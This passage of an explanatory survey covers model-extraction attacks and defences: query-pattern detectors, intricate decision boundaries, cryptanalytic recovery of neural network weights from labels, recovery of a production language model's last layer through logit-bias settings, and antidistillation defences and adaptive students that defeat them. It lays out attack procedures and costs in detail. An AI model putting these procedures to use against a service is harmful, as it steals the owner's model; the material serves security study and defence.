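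Judging several queries together lets the service tolerate some unusual honest inputs. Mei and colleagues tested the detector on a classifier trained on MNIST, using digits from another dataset as honest queries and images of clothing as attack queries. When they set the threshold to let 95% of the honest queries through, the detector missed only 2% to 6% of the attack queries, but the other 5% of honest queries would get random labels.

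Since the service judges an account by its recent queries, an attacker could try to hide unfamiliar images among realistic ones. Mei and colleagues interspersed the two evenly, with at most about one realistic image for every ten unfamiliar ones, and trained a clone on all the answers. They compared it with a clone trained only on the realistic images.

| Target's data | Realistic images | Mixed queries, undefended | Mixed queries, D-ADD | Realistic images only |
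|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 98.72% | 10.81% | 91.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.38% | 11.01% | 36.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.44% | 27.46% | 70.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.72% | 14.03% | 33.16% |
| Flowers-17 | 500 | 85.88% | 12.35% | 51.76% |

They call the defence robust if mixing produces a worse clone than the realistic images alone, and D-ADD met this criterion every time. The test shows that adding many unfamiliar images doesn't help an attacker, but not that D-ADD stops one who has realistic images, because the last column is itself a successful attack. An account that sends only the 5,000 realistic CIFAR-10 images looks like an honest customer, so it should get correct labels for nearly all of them, for 50 cents. The resulting clone is far better than the mixed one.

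Mixed queries might also work better with a larger share of realistic images, or if the attacker could recognise the random labels. If the server draws a new label each time, the attacker can often recognise them by sending the same image twice.

The test involved D-ADD, not EDM, but the last column matters for EDM too, because any service that labels ordinary images correctly will also label these realistic images correctly. A clone trained on these 5,000 images reached 70.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the original EDM test, a clone with the same type of network reached 68.50% using up to 50,000 unfamiliar images. Guo and colleagues accept that theft is generally inevitable if the attacker's images are close enough to the target's and the query budget is large enough.

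Mei and colleagues reply that someone with enough such images doesn't need to steal a model, because they could train one themselves. That is true if the images come with labels, but unlabelled photographs are often much easier to collect, and the attacker gets the labels for them from the service.

D-ADD is vulnerable to an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. Mei and colleagues estimate that this would take thousands of accounts. The query monitor of Yan and colleagues has the same weakness, but EDM and MISLEADER do not, because they answer every account in the same way. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the same criticism of several defences that look for suspicious patterns in a single client's queries, including Model-Guardian.

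## Non-linear and deliberately intricate boundaries

A model's owner may hope that its decision boundary is too complicated to copy, even when every user gets the same truthful answers. This could mean that the boundary has more parameters to recover, that it defeats attacks designed for simple shapes, or that nobody can approximate it well. A boundary can have one of these properties without the others.

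Suppose each input x is a number between 0 and 1, and the target model labels it positive when sin(ωx) is above zero, with ω = 1,000π. The label changes every 0.001, so the boundary consists of 999 points, although the model has a single parameter. Bisection between a positive and a negative input finds only one of those points, and a clone with one threshold is right about half the time.

An attacker who knows the formula can start at x = 0.000001 and double x until the answer turns negative, which takes ten doublings. Another 17 bisections between the last two inputs locate the first change of label precisely enough to predict more than 99% of labels. Without the formula, an attacker can send 10,000 random inputs for $1 and give each new input the label of the nearest queried one. This clone agrees with the target on about 95% of inputs.

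### Richness and the number of queries

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a model class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a model for each possible labelling of them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that don't lie on one line, because there is a line for each of the eight possible labellings. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If the points form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

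Straight lines therefore have a VC dimension of three, the same as their number of parameters. But the sine models have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because for any n, some set of n points can be given every possible labelling by varying ω.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recall how the VC dimension affects passive learning. Let D be the VC dimension and ν the error of the best model in the class. To get within ε of that error, a learner needs about

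D · (ν + ε)/ε²

labelled examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and for some data no learner can manage with fewer. If the attacker's class contains the target and the service answers truthfully, ν is zero and the formula becomes D/ε. With ε = 0.01, each additional unit of VC dimension then costs the attacker about 100 queries, or one cent at Amazon's price.

If the attacker picks a class that doesn't contain the target, more queries can't reduce the clone's disagreement with the target below ν, the smallest that any model in the class can achieve. Active learning also loses much of its advantage, because in the worst case it needs at least D · ν²/ε² labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention a possible defence of this kind, in which the attacker tries to learn a halfspace but the server answers with a decision tree, though they say its effect on query synthesis is unclear. The attacker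 can respond by training a richer type of clone, but its higher VC dimension requires more queries.

These are worst-case figures for a whole class, and the number of queries active learning needs also depends on the particular target. Suppose a target answers "positive" only in one interval 0.001 wide. Finding that interval can take about a thousand queries, although bisection then locates its ends quickly. But a clone that always answers "negative" is already right on 99.9% of evenly spread inputs. Small regions take many queries to find because they contain few inputs, and for the same reason missing one barely lowers the clone's fidelity. Missing a region matters more if the attacker needs it for evasion, or if there are thousands of such regions, as in a large forest.

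### Polynomial boundaries

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes. A kernel SVM can have a curved boundary. It compares the input x with stored training examples x₁, …, xₙ, called support vectors, and answers with the sign of

α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

The kernel K measures the similarity between two inputs, x and x′, and the polynomial kernel is K(x, x′) = (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)ᵖ. Multiplying it out gives products of up to p features. With two features and p = 2, the terms are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², apart from constant factors. A quadratic boundary in the plane is therefore a linear boundary in a space with these six terms as coordinates. For d features, there are C(d + p, p) terms, the number of ways to choose p items from d + p.

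Tramèr and colleagues argue that an attacker can use this to run the Lowd-Meek line search against a polynomial kernel SVM, by working in the expanded space. Chandrasekaran and colleagues object that the attacker can send only real inputs, and many points in the expanded space don't correspond to any real input. The line search changes one coordinate at a time, but raising x₁ from 1 to 2 also raises x₁² from 1 to 4.

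The attacker can avoid this problem by bisecting between real inputs and using the expanded space only for the algebra. Each boundary point gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. For example, suppose the secret boundary is the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. A general quadratic boundary has six weights, but only their ratios matter, so five suitable points on the circle are enough to solve for it. One known label then shows which side is positive.

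For 20 features and an error of 0.01, the costs are roughly as follows, assuming 20 queries for each bisection and ignoring the few needed to find inputs with different labels:

| Boundary | Terms | Passive learning (D/ε) | Bisection and equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21 | 2,100 queries, $0.21 | 400 queries, $0.04 |
| Quadratic | 231 | 23,100 queries, $2.31 | 4,600 queries, $0.46 |
| Cubic | 1,771 | 177,100 queries, $17.71 | 35,400 queries, $3.54 |

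Rounding errors could force the attacker to bisect for longer, particularly with cubic boundaries. Still, curving the boundary only multiplies the attacker's work by a factor that the attacker can calculate beforehand.

With 100 features and p = 5, there are about 97 million terms, and solving for all of them would take nearly two billion queries, costing $193,000. But if the owner trained the SVM on 10,000 examples, at most 10,000 support vectors determine all those weights. The boundary is then much simpler than one with 97 million independent weights, and a clone may approximate it without recovering every weight.

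### Kernel machines and small networks copied from labels

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), cannot be expanded into a finite list of terms. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the bound above gives the attacker no guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless copied RBF-kernel SVMs from labels in 2016. In their adaptive attack, they sent random inputs, trained a clone, then sent new inputs near the clone's boundary and retrained it. They tried several values of γ and kept the one that fitted best. With about 2,050 queries on average, the clones agreed with their targets on more than 99% of inputs. The same method had needed 827 queries to reach 99% on linear models, so the curved boundary multiplied the number of queries by about two and a half.

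Choosing queries carefully helped less against other complicated boundaries. For models with more than two classes, searching along lines worked no better than sending random inputs, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several boundaries. For neural networks, neither line searches nor the adaptive method did much better than random queries. The clones made with about 108,200 queries, which cost $11, agreed with the networks on 98.24% of inputs drawn from the whole feature space, slightly less than on the test data.

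These networks were tiny, with 20 hidden neurons and about 1,100 parameters on average. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker with a larger query budget would be better off than an honest customer. Their results suggest that intricate boundaries obstruct attacks designed for simple shapes, but random queries were still enough to approximate these networks well.

A more complex model can even reveal more than a simpler one. Kernel logistic regression, which combines kernels with probability scores, contains some of its training examples in the same way as a kernel SVM. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 images of handwritten digits and solved for its 1,490 unknowns using about 5,000 queries. Each query returned ten class probabilities, which gave them 50,000 equations in total. The solution included recognisable versions of the training images.

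Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the number of queries needed for the attack on RBF-kernel SVMs. In each round, their attacker generates random inputs and scores them with the clone, which requires no queries to the service. The attacker then queries the service only on the input with the score closest to zero, where the clone is least certain, and retrains the clone.

| Data set | Queries, earlier method | Queries, new method | Clone accuracy, earlier method | Clone accuracy, new method |
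|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 1,001 | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 119 | 99.3% | 96.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10,901 | 48 | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 166 | 98.5% | 94.8% |

They report that the new method needs between 5 and 224 times fewer queries. However, it also produced a less accurate clone on three of the four data sets, so part of the saving may come from stopping earlier. The Adult result is odd, because 48 labels can't determine a detailed boundary in about a hundred features. Presumably a very simple rule gives the target's answer on nearly all the test inputs. If so, the target was easy to copy because its boundary was simple where the data lay, however complex a boundary that type of model could have produced.

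### Reading a network's weights from its boundary

Cryptographers have found that the shape of a neural network's decision boundary can reveal its weights. Their attacks target networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network's scores are linear in the input and the decision boundary is flat, so the boundary can bend only where a neuron switches.

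Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use these bends to extract networks with label-only access:

1. The attacker finds a point on the decision boundary.
2. They move along the flat piece of boundary around it until it bends. At the bend, some neuron's weighted sum is zero.
3. From enough bends, they work out that neuron's weights up to a common factor.
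4. They determine on which side of its switching surface the neuron is active.
5. Once they know a whole layer, they can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Suppose a network outputs "positive" when x₂ is greater than 2·max(0, x₁ − 1). The boundary runs along x₂ = 0 until x₁ = 1, then climbs with a slope of 2. It bends at (1, 0) because the neuron max(0, x₁ − 1) switches on there. If the boundary of another class bends at (1, 5) because of the same neuron, the line through both bends is the neuron's switching surface, x₁ = 1.

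Determining each neuron's active side had been the main obstacle. The attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* had to try every combination of active sides for a layer's neurons, and it succeeded only on networks with at most four neurons. Carlini and colleagues found a polynomial-time method. They extracted all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using an ordinary multi-core server with a graphics processor. The earlier attack would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps on this network.

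A polynomial number of queries can still be expensive. A label for one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so an attacker needs at least nine million labels to recover 935,370 independent parameters to 32 bits each. Those labels would cost $900 at Amazon's price. An attacker who wants only similar predictions doesn't need that precision.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can fail, for instance on a network designed to resist it. If a neuron has no effect on the shape of the boundary, the attack cannot find its weights. Adding such neurons to a network would protect their weights but not the network's predictions, because the attacker can reproduce the labels without those weights.

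Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, identify a more serious problem, which is that some neurons are active for practically every input. They never switch, so they cause no visible bends, yet they still influence the later layers. One such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it leads to substantial errors in the clone. Ito and colleagues found that, in trained networks, the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth.

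A neuron that never switches acts as a linear function, so they also found a way around it by working out its effect from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The clone may have different weights from the target, but it gives the same outputs as long as the neurons that never switched stay in their usual state. An owner who deliberately added neurons that are always active would therefore gain little against this version of the attack.

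A later paper, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), replaces the slow step in such attacks, which sorts the bends by neuron, and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. The tests covered fully connected networks and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses another obstacle, finding each neuron's active side. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker doesn't know how the network is built.

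### Why exact extraction needs clean answers

All these attacks depend on locating the boundary very precisely, so wrong labels should harm them far more than they harm an attacker who trains a clone on random queries. If the server flips each answer with probability 0.1 and draws fresh noise every time, the attacker can still repeat each query and take the majority answer. By the voting bound for fixed flip probabilities, nine million different inputs would need 238 repeats each for all the votes to be right with 95% probability. This would raise the price from $900 to about $214,000.

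Noise confined to inputs near the boundary, or weights that vary with each query, should hinder the attack more. A service that rounds its inputs, for example by accepting only whole-number pixel values, also limits how closely an attacker can approach a bend.

These measures might be hardly noticeable to customers, but they protect only the model's exact weights. An attacker can still train a clone on the model's answers.

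### Fractal boundaries and snake traps

Designers of watermark detectors have deliberately made boundaries intricate. Quiring and colleagues describe detectors with polynomial or fractal boundaries, as well as "snake traps", which are small indents in the boundary. Furon and Bas introduced these traps to stop attackers who take a random walk along the edge of the region the detector labels "marked".

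A fractal boundary has jagged detail at every scale. One way to draw one is to replace the middle third of a straight segment with the other two sides of an equilateral triangle, then repeat this on each of the four shorter segments, and so on. An attacker who measures the slope over a tiny distance learns the direction of one small edge, which reveals little about the boundary's overall direction.

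The detail matters much less at a larger scale. If a straight boundary of length 1 across a square with sides of length 1 is divided into 100 pieces, and each piece is turned into a fractal of this kind, the new boundary stays within 0.003 of the straight line. A clone with the straight boundary disagrees with the fractal model on less than 0.1% of evenly spread inputs.

Even the Lowd-Meek attack should work despite such small deviations, because it moves a full unit away from the boundary before measuring the other weights. In the earlier two-feature example, deviations of 0.003 would change the estimated weight by only about 1%.

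If the owner uses one large fractal instead of 100 small ones, the straight clone disagrees with the owner's model on 8.7% of inputs, but the owner has also changed 8.7% of the original model's labels. Any boundary roughened after training has the same trade-off: the clone's disagreement is matched by changes to the original labels. As with random flips, if the original was more accurate, a thief who recovers it has a better model than the service.

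The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack on watermark detectors starts at a point on the detector's boundary, estimates the boundary's direction from yes-or-no answers, and searches for the smallest change that removes the watermark. It is guaranteed to find the best solution only for convex boundaries, but Quiring and colleagues note that it also gives suitable results on non-linear detectors by following the boundary's envelope, a smoother outline that ignores the jagged detail.

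An indent in the decision boundary can stop an attacker who follows the boundary in small steps, but larger steps can pass over it. An attacker who knows about these snake traps could jump across them, or fit a clone to widely spaced points. If the indents are small, leaving them out makes the clone only slightly less accurate.

Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme by Furon and Bas, uses several watermarks and checks a signal only against the nearest one. This makes it harder for an attacker to combine measurements from signals that are far apart, since they may concern different watermarks. The equivalent in machine learning would be an ensemble in which the input determines which member answers. A clone with several pieces could still reproduce such a boundary if each piece covers enough inputs to learn from.

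### Enclosing the data with a second boundary

An ordinary two-class model labels every input, including many that look nothing like its training data. Biggio and colleagues proposed adding a one-class model, which learns a tight boundary around the training data and treats everything outside it as implausible. Quiring and colleagues call the combination a 1.5-class classifier. It gives the two-class model's label for inputs inside the boundary, and the service can answer at random or block the user when an input falls outside.

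The extra boundary excludes most of the queries that simple extraction attacks send. If the enclosed region covers half the range of each of 20 features, an input drawn uniformly from the full range falls inside it about once in a million attempts. The line search also works less well, because it changes one feature by large amounts and leaves the others fixed.

Quiring and colleagues tested the idea on a watermark detector with 50 greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels. They made variations of each watermarked image by adding or removing noise, compressing it and changing its brightness or contrast. The detector measured the average distance from a submitted image to the three nearest variations, and returned random answers if this distance exceeded a threshold.

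They then ran the Blind Newton attack. With a threshold between 3,000 and 10,000, the attack badly damaged the images and the watermark was still detectable at the end. With a higher threshold, more of the attack's queries stayed within the enclosed region, and the attacker could once again remove the watermark without spoiling the image. A lower threshold made false alarms more likely, and the attack began to follow the edge of the enclosed region instead.

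The experiment tested the defence against one attack on watermarks, not against the cloning of a machine-learning model. Quiring and colleagues also used an attacker who started from implausible images, whereas an adaptive attacker would start from realistic ones and keep changes small. If the service draws a new random answer each time, an attacker can also find the edge of the region by repeating queries, though one with enough realistic inputs never has to query outside it.

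### Reshaping the regions of a neural network

Beowulf, a defence from 2024, reshapes a classifier's decision regions to make them harder to copy. How well this works depends on where the regions change. Changes away from ordinary images can waste queries from an attacker who uses unrelated or computer-generated images, but not from one who has realistic images. A convincing adaptive test would therefore need to include realistic queries, and clones trained only on the answers that seem reliable.

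Adversarial training also changes the boundary, though its purpose is to prevent evasion. The owner adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data and gives them the labels of the originals, so that small alterations no longer change the model's answer. This should help an attacker who wants a clone. If every input within a certain distance of an image has the same label, a single query reveals the label for all of them. The attacker can then add altered copies of the image to the clone's training data without making more queries. The boundary may still be curved and complicated, but the attacker needs fewer queries to learn how the model labels inputs close to realistic ones.

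### Can others learn what the owner learned?

A general objection to complex boundaries as a defence is that the owner learned the boundary from a finite number of labelled examples, so someone else with similar inputs and the target's labels should be able to learn it too.

The attacker may even have an easier task than the owner. Real data contain mistakes and ambiguous cases, so the owner typically can't find a model that fits every label. But the target's answers all come from one model, so a clone of the same type can fit them perfectly. Suppose the best possible model is wrong on 5% of real inputs and the owner wants to get within one percentage point of that error rate. Under the passive-learning formula, the owner needs about 600 examples per unit of VC dimension, but an attacker who wants to match the owner's model on 99% of inputs needs only about 100.

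Having enough labels doesn't guarantee that fitting a model to them is feasible. Carlini and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1993 proof that deciding whether a network of three neurons with yes-or-no outputs can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. But that result covers the worst possible examples and assumes the learner cannot choose the inputs. Baum had shown in 1991 that a learner who can choose them can learn networks of up to four neurons in polynomial time. In practice, the owner has already shown that an ordinary training method works on the data, and an attacker with similar inputs can use the same method.

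Those inputs may be hard to obtain. The owner of a medical classifier may have scans that no outsider can collect, and invented images may not show how the model behaves on real ones. The amount of data also matters, because labels for a million inputs cost $100 at Amazon's price, but labels for a billion cost $100,000. The owner may also have started from a model trained on other data, so the labelled examples may not contain everything the owner's model learned.

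The objection also implies only that the attacker's model can reach a similar accuracy. Its fidelity to the target may still be limited, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Training on the target's own answers reduces this disagreement where the target's mistakes follow a pattern, but it helps little with the exact position of the boundary where the attacker has few inputs.

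The argument fails completely for details that the owner didn't learn from data. An owner could use a secret hash to decide the labels in many tiny regions, and no number of answers from other regions would help an attacker predict them. This usually makes the service less accurate, as repeatable label flips do, but not where both labels are equally likely to be right. If that is true of 5% of inputs, the owner can let the hash label them without lowering the expected accuracy. An attacker would then have to guess the label of any such region they haven't queried, and the clone would disagree with the service on about 2.5% of all inputs.

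This slightly limits the fidelity of a copy if there are too many regions for an attacker to query. It could hinder a spammer who wants to know how a filter treats a borderline message, but a thief who resells predictions would lose no accuracy, because a guess on those inputs is right as often as the service is.

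## Random sampling in language models

Where two answers are equally acceptable, a service can choose between them at random without losing accuracy. Language models make such choices all the time. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

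The service draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. As τ approaches zero, the service always picks the highest-scoring token, while at high temperatures even unlikely tokens come up often. A customer who asks the same question twice therefore usually gets different answers, although nobody designed this randomness as a defence.

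### What samples reveal

A server that flips labels hides a definite answer behind noise. With a language model, the distribution itself is what the attacker wants to copy, and every sampled token is unbiased evidence of it. If the next word is "red" with probability p, then the share of "red" among n samples is p on average, with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n):

| Samples | Typical error for p = 0.3 | Typical error for p = 0.001 |
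|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.0032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00046 | 0.000032 |

Taking a hundred times as many samples makes the error in an estimated probability ten times smaller. Rare words need the most samples. The attacker needs about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value.

Most attackers don't need to repeat a prompt. They collect answers to many different prompts and train a clone to maximise the probability it gives to the sampled tokens. Suppose "red" has a true probability of 0.3 and the clone gives it probability q. The average log-probability of the samples is 0.3 ln q + 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.3. Training on samples therefore moves the clone towards the target's distribution, and the randomness averages out across prompts.

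Sampling reveals more than fixed answers would. At temperature zero, an attacker sees "blue" whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99, but can tell the difference from repeated samples at a temperature above zero. Raising the temperature further doesn't hide the probabilities. At τ = 2, two words with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 come up 55% and 45% of the time, and an attacker who knows τ can calculate the original probabilities from these frequencies. Sampling only from the k most likely tokens does hide the probabilities of the other tokens, because they never appear.

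### Finding the last layer from the scores

An attacker who wants a model's parameters can learn more from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens than from the text it generates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these scores to recover the last layer of commercial OpenAI models.

The last layer of a language model is linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each token. The hidden dimension h is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

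Consider a model with h = 2 and four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts give these scores:

| Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third list is the sum of the first two. Every further prompt will also give a combination of those two lists, so an attacker who sees only the scores can conclude that h = 2.

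For a real model, the attacker collects lists of scores for more than h random prompts and applies singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the first h directions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them their estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

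The same calculation recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G, because a model with the last layer WG and hidden states multiplied by G⁻¹ would give exactly the same scores. For models that normalise their hidden states to a fixed length, Carlini and colleagues show how to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis one layer deeper, where the shape of the set of hidden states can reveal a narrow layer underneath.

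No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker could add a large bias to four tokens, which brought them into the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bias then gave the four tokens' scores relative to that token's score. At four scores per query, finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes at least a million queries.

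The attack was still cheap. Finding the dimension of OpenAI's ada model cost $1 and extracting its last layer cost $4. For babbage, the same steps cost $2 and $12. For one version of GPT-3.5, finding the dimension cost $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions. But one layer can't produce text by itself, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

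Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack as long as customers can set biases. An attacker can find a token's relative score from the smallest bias that makes the service return it. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score. It relies on the service returning the most likely token, so random sampling would interfere with it. The attacker could instead raise the biases of two tokens until the service returns almost nothing else, then estimate the gap between their scores from how often each appears. But estimating one gap to within 0.01 would take about 40,000 samples. Sampling can therefore greatly increase the number of queries needed to recover parameters, if the service hides its log-probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature to zero.

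### Noise on the scores and changes to the services

Noise makes the hidden dimension harder to detect. If the third list of scores in the example became 4.1, 2.9, 7.0 and 5.2, it would no longer be an exact combination of the other two, and the attacker would have to decide whether the difference was noise or a third dimension. Carlini and colleagues expect enough noise to prevent the attack. They added noise that stayed the same whenever a prompt was repeated, and write that more noise makes extraction harder but the outputs less useful. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each score typically changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 15%.

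Noise that is independent between prompts should still average out over many prompts. If it has the same strength for every token, it adds equal variation in all directions, so the h directions the model uses eventually stand out again. Small rounding errors had no noticeable effect on the attack, which found the same dimension with the same number of queries when Carlini and colleagues stored a LLaMA model's weights with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

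They also describe how the owner can fake the dimension by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random numbers, weighted so lightly that the model's predictions barely change. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing. Google and OpenAI both changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, using measures like those the paper suggests. The paper's suggestions include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing queries that use both biases and log-probabilities, since access to both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. These measures restrict what customers can see and control, and don't depend on randomness.

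### Antidistillation sampling

Most attackers want a model's abilities, not its weights. They can copy these abilities through distillation, training a student model (the clone) on the outputs of a teacher model (the target). Owners compress an ensemble into a single model in much the same way. The most useful outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

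Since unbiased samples teach the student the right distribution, a defence has to bias them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, favour tokens that the teacher considers plausible but that would make a student worse at a chosen task. The owner doesn't know which student the attacker will train, so a small proxy model takes its place. The method has three steps:

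1. Before answering any queries, the owner calculates how to change the proxy's weights so that its error on the task rises fastest. The owner stores a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance ε in that direction.
2. For each new token, both copies compute the log-probabilities of all candidates. The difference between the damaged and the original copy, divided by ε, gives each candidate a value Δ.
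3. The service multiplies the teacher's probability for each candidate by exp(λΔ), rescales the results to sum to 1, and draws a token.

If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should push a student in the harmful direction. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of λΔ are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The service then draws them with probabilities of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10, so the second token becomes the most likely.

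Collecting more samples doesn't remove this bias. An attacker who knew the proxy, the task and λ could calculate the adjustment and correct for it, so the owner has to keep at least some of these secret. Even without that correction, a student that reproduced the altered distribution exactly would solve as many problems as the defended teacher, so the defence relies on students learning imperfectly from a limited number of traces.

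Savani and colleagues defended a teacher with 7 billion parameters and trained a 3-billion-parameter student from a different model family than the proxy. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH. In one comparison, training on the defended teacher's traces left the student worse than before distillation, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature alone did the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

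However, accuracy doesn't show how readable the traces are. At a setting where the teacher solved 82% of problems, a published example reads normally apart from a few stray words. At a setting where it solved 71%, another example begins with strings of unrelated words and a refusal to help, then solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports ungrammatical text and loops of repeated tokens, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch to another language. Both papers propose rival defences, but the published examples support their criticism.

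### Defensive output generation

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) build the bias into the model. Their method, defensive output generation, retrains only the teacher's last layer, the same one that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Training rewards both correct text and predictions that differ from those of a small proxy model. The second reward applies only to reasoning tokens, so the final answer should stay correct. The retraining took 100 steps and adds no computation when the service answers a query.

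The following changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are for a 7-billion-parameter teacher retrained on GSM8K. ARC and CommonsenseQA test scientific and everyday reasoning.

| Test | Defended teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

Li and colleagues do not make clear what the students' losses are measured against. They describe the comparison model in one place as a student distilled from the undefended teacher, and in another as the student before any distillation. If the second description is correct, the traces made the students worse rather than merely failing to help them.

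The defence is also sensitive to how strongly it is applied. Raising the weight of the second reward to about three times its usual value reduced the performance of both teacher and student to almost zero. At the usual setting, the reasoning contains many expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and Li and colleagues show a rare failure with mixed languages and disruptive words. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the text changes topic abruptly and repeats itself in different words, which makes it hard for users to follow.

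### Students that choose what to learn from

In these tests, the attacker trains on every trace equally. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gives more weight to useful traces. The attacker calculates how much a training step on each trace would reduce the student's error on a separate set of problems, and the trace's weight grows exponentially with the expected reduction. Garbled traces then have little effect on the student. The attacker doesn't need to make extra queries or rewrite the traces.

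They also tested a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts, which multiplies powers of the teacher's and a proxy's token probabilities. It moves the output towards what a small model would write, whereas DOGe moves it away. The results on GSM8K were:

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive weights | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
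| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

With equal weights, antidistillation sampling appears to lower the student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by only five. Against the adaptive student, it lowers both scores by about five points, and the service takes almost three times as long to write its answers. On MATH, the student trained on undefended traces scored 15%, and adaptive weighting raised the score of the student trained on defended traces from 9% to 13%. Allouah and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on what attackers can recover, since a real attacker could also choose new prompts or rewrite the traces. They note that Li and colleagues did not test DOGe against an adaptive student.

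Paraphrasing defended traces doesn't reliably make them useful for training a student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that paraphrasing its defended traces made the student worse, because it further damaged the structure of the reasoning. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which defends traces by changing their style, a stronger paraphrasing program also failed to restore the student's accuracy. Neither result concerns antidistillation sampling or DOGe. Paraphrasing programs mainly change words and sentence order, so they are unlikely to repair broken reasoning. A model that could repair it might be able to write useful traces without the teacher.

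Further training after distillation works better. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious attacker wouldn't stop at distillation. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts many problems and training makes its correct answers more likely. They applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The defended traces produced worse students at first. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings almost matched a student trained on undefended traces, and did better than one that had skipped distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher nearly useless.

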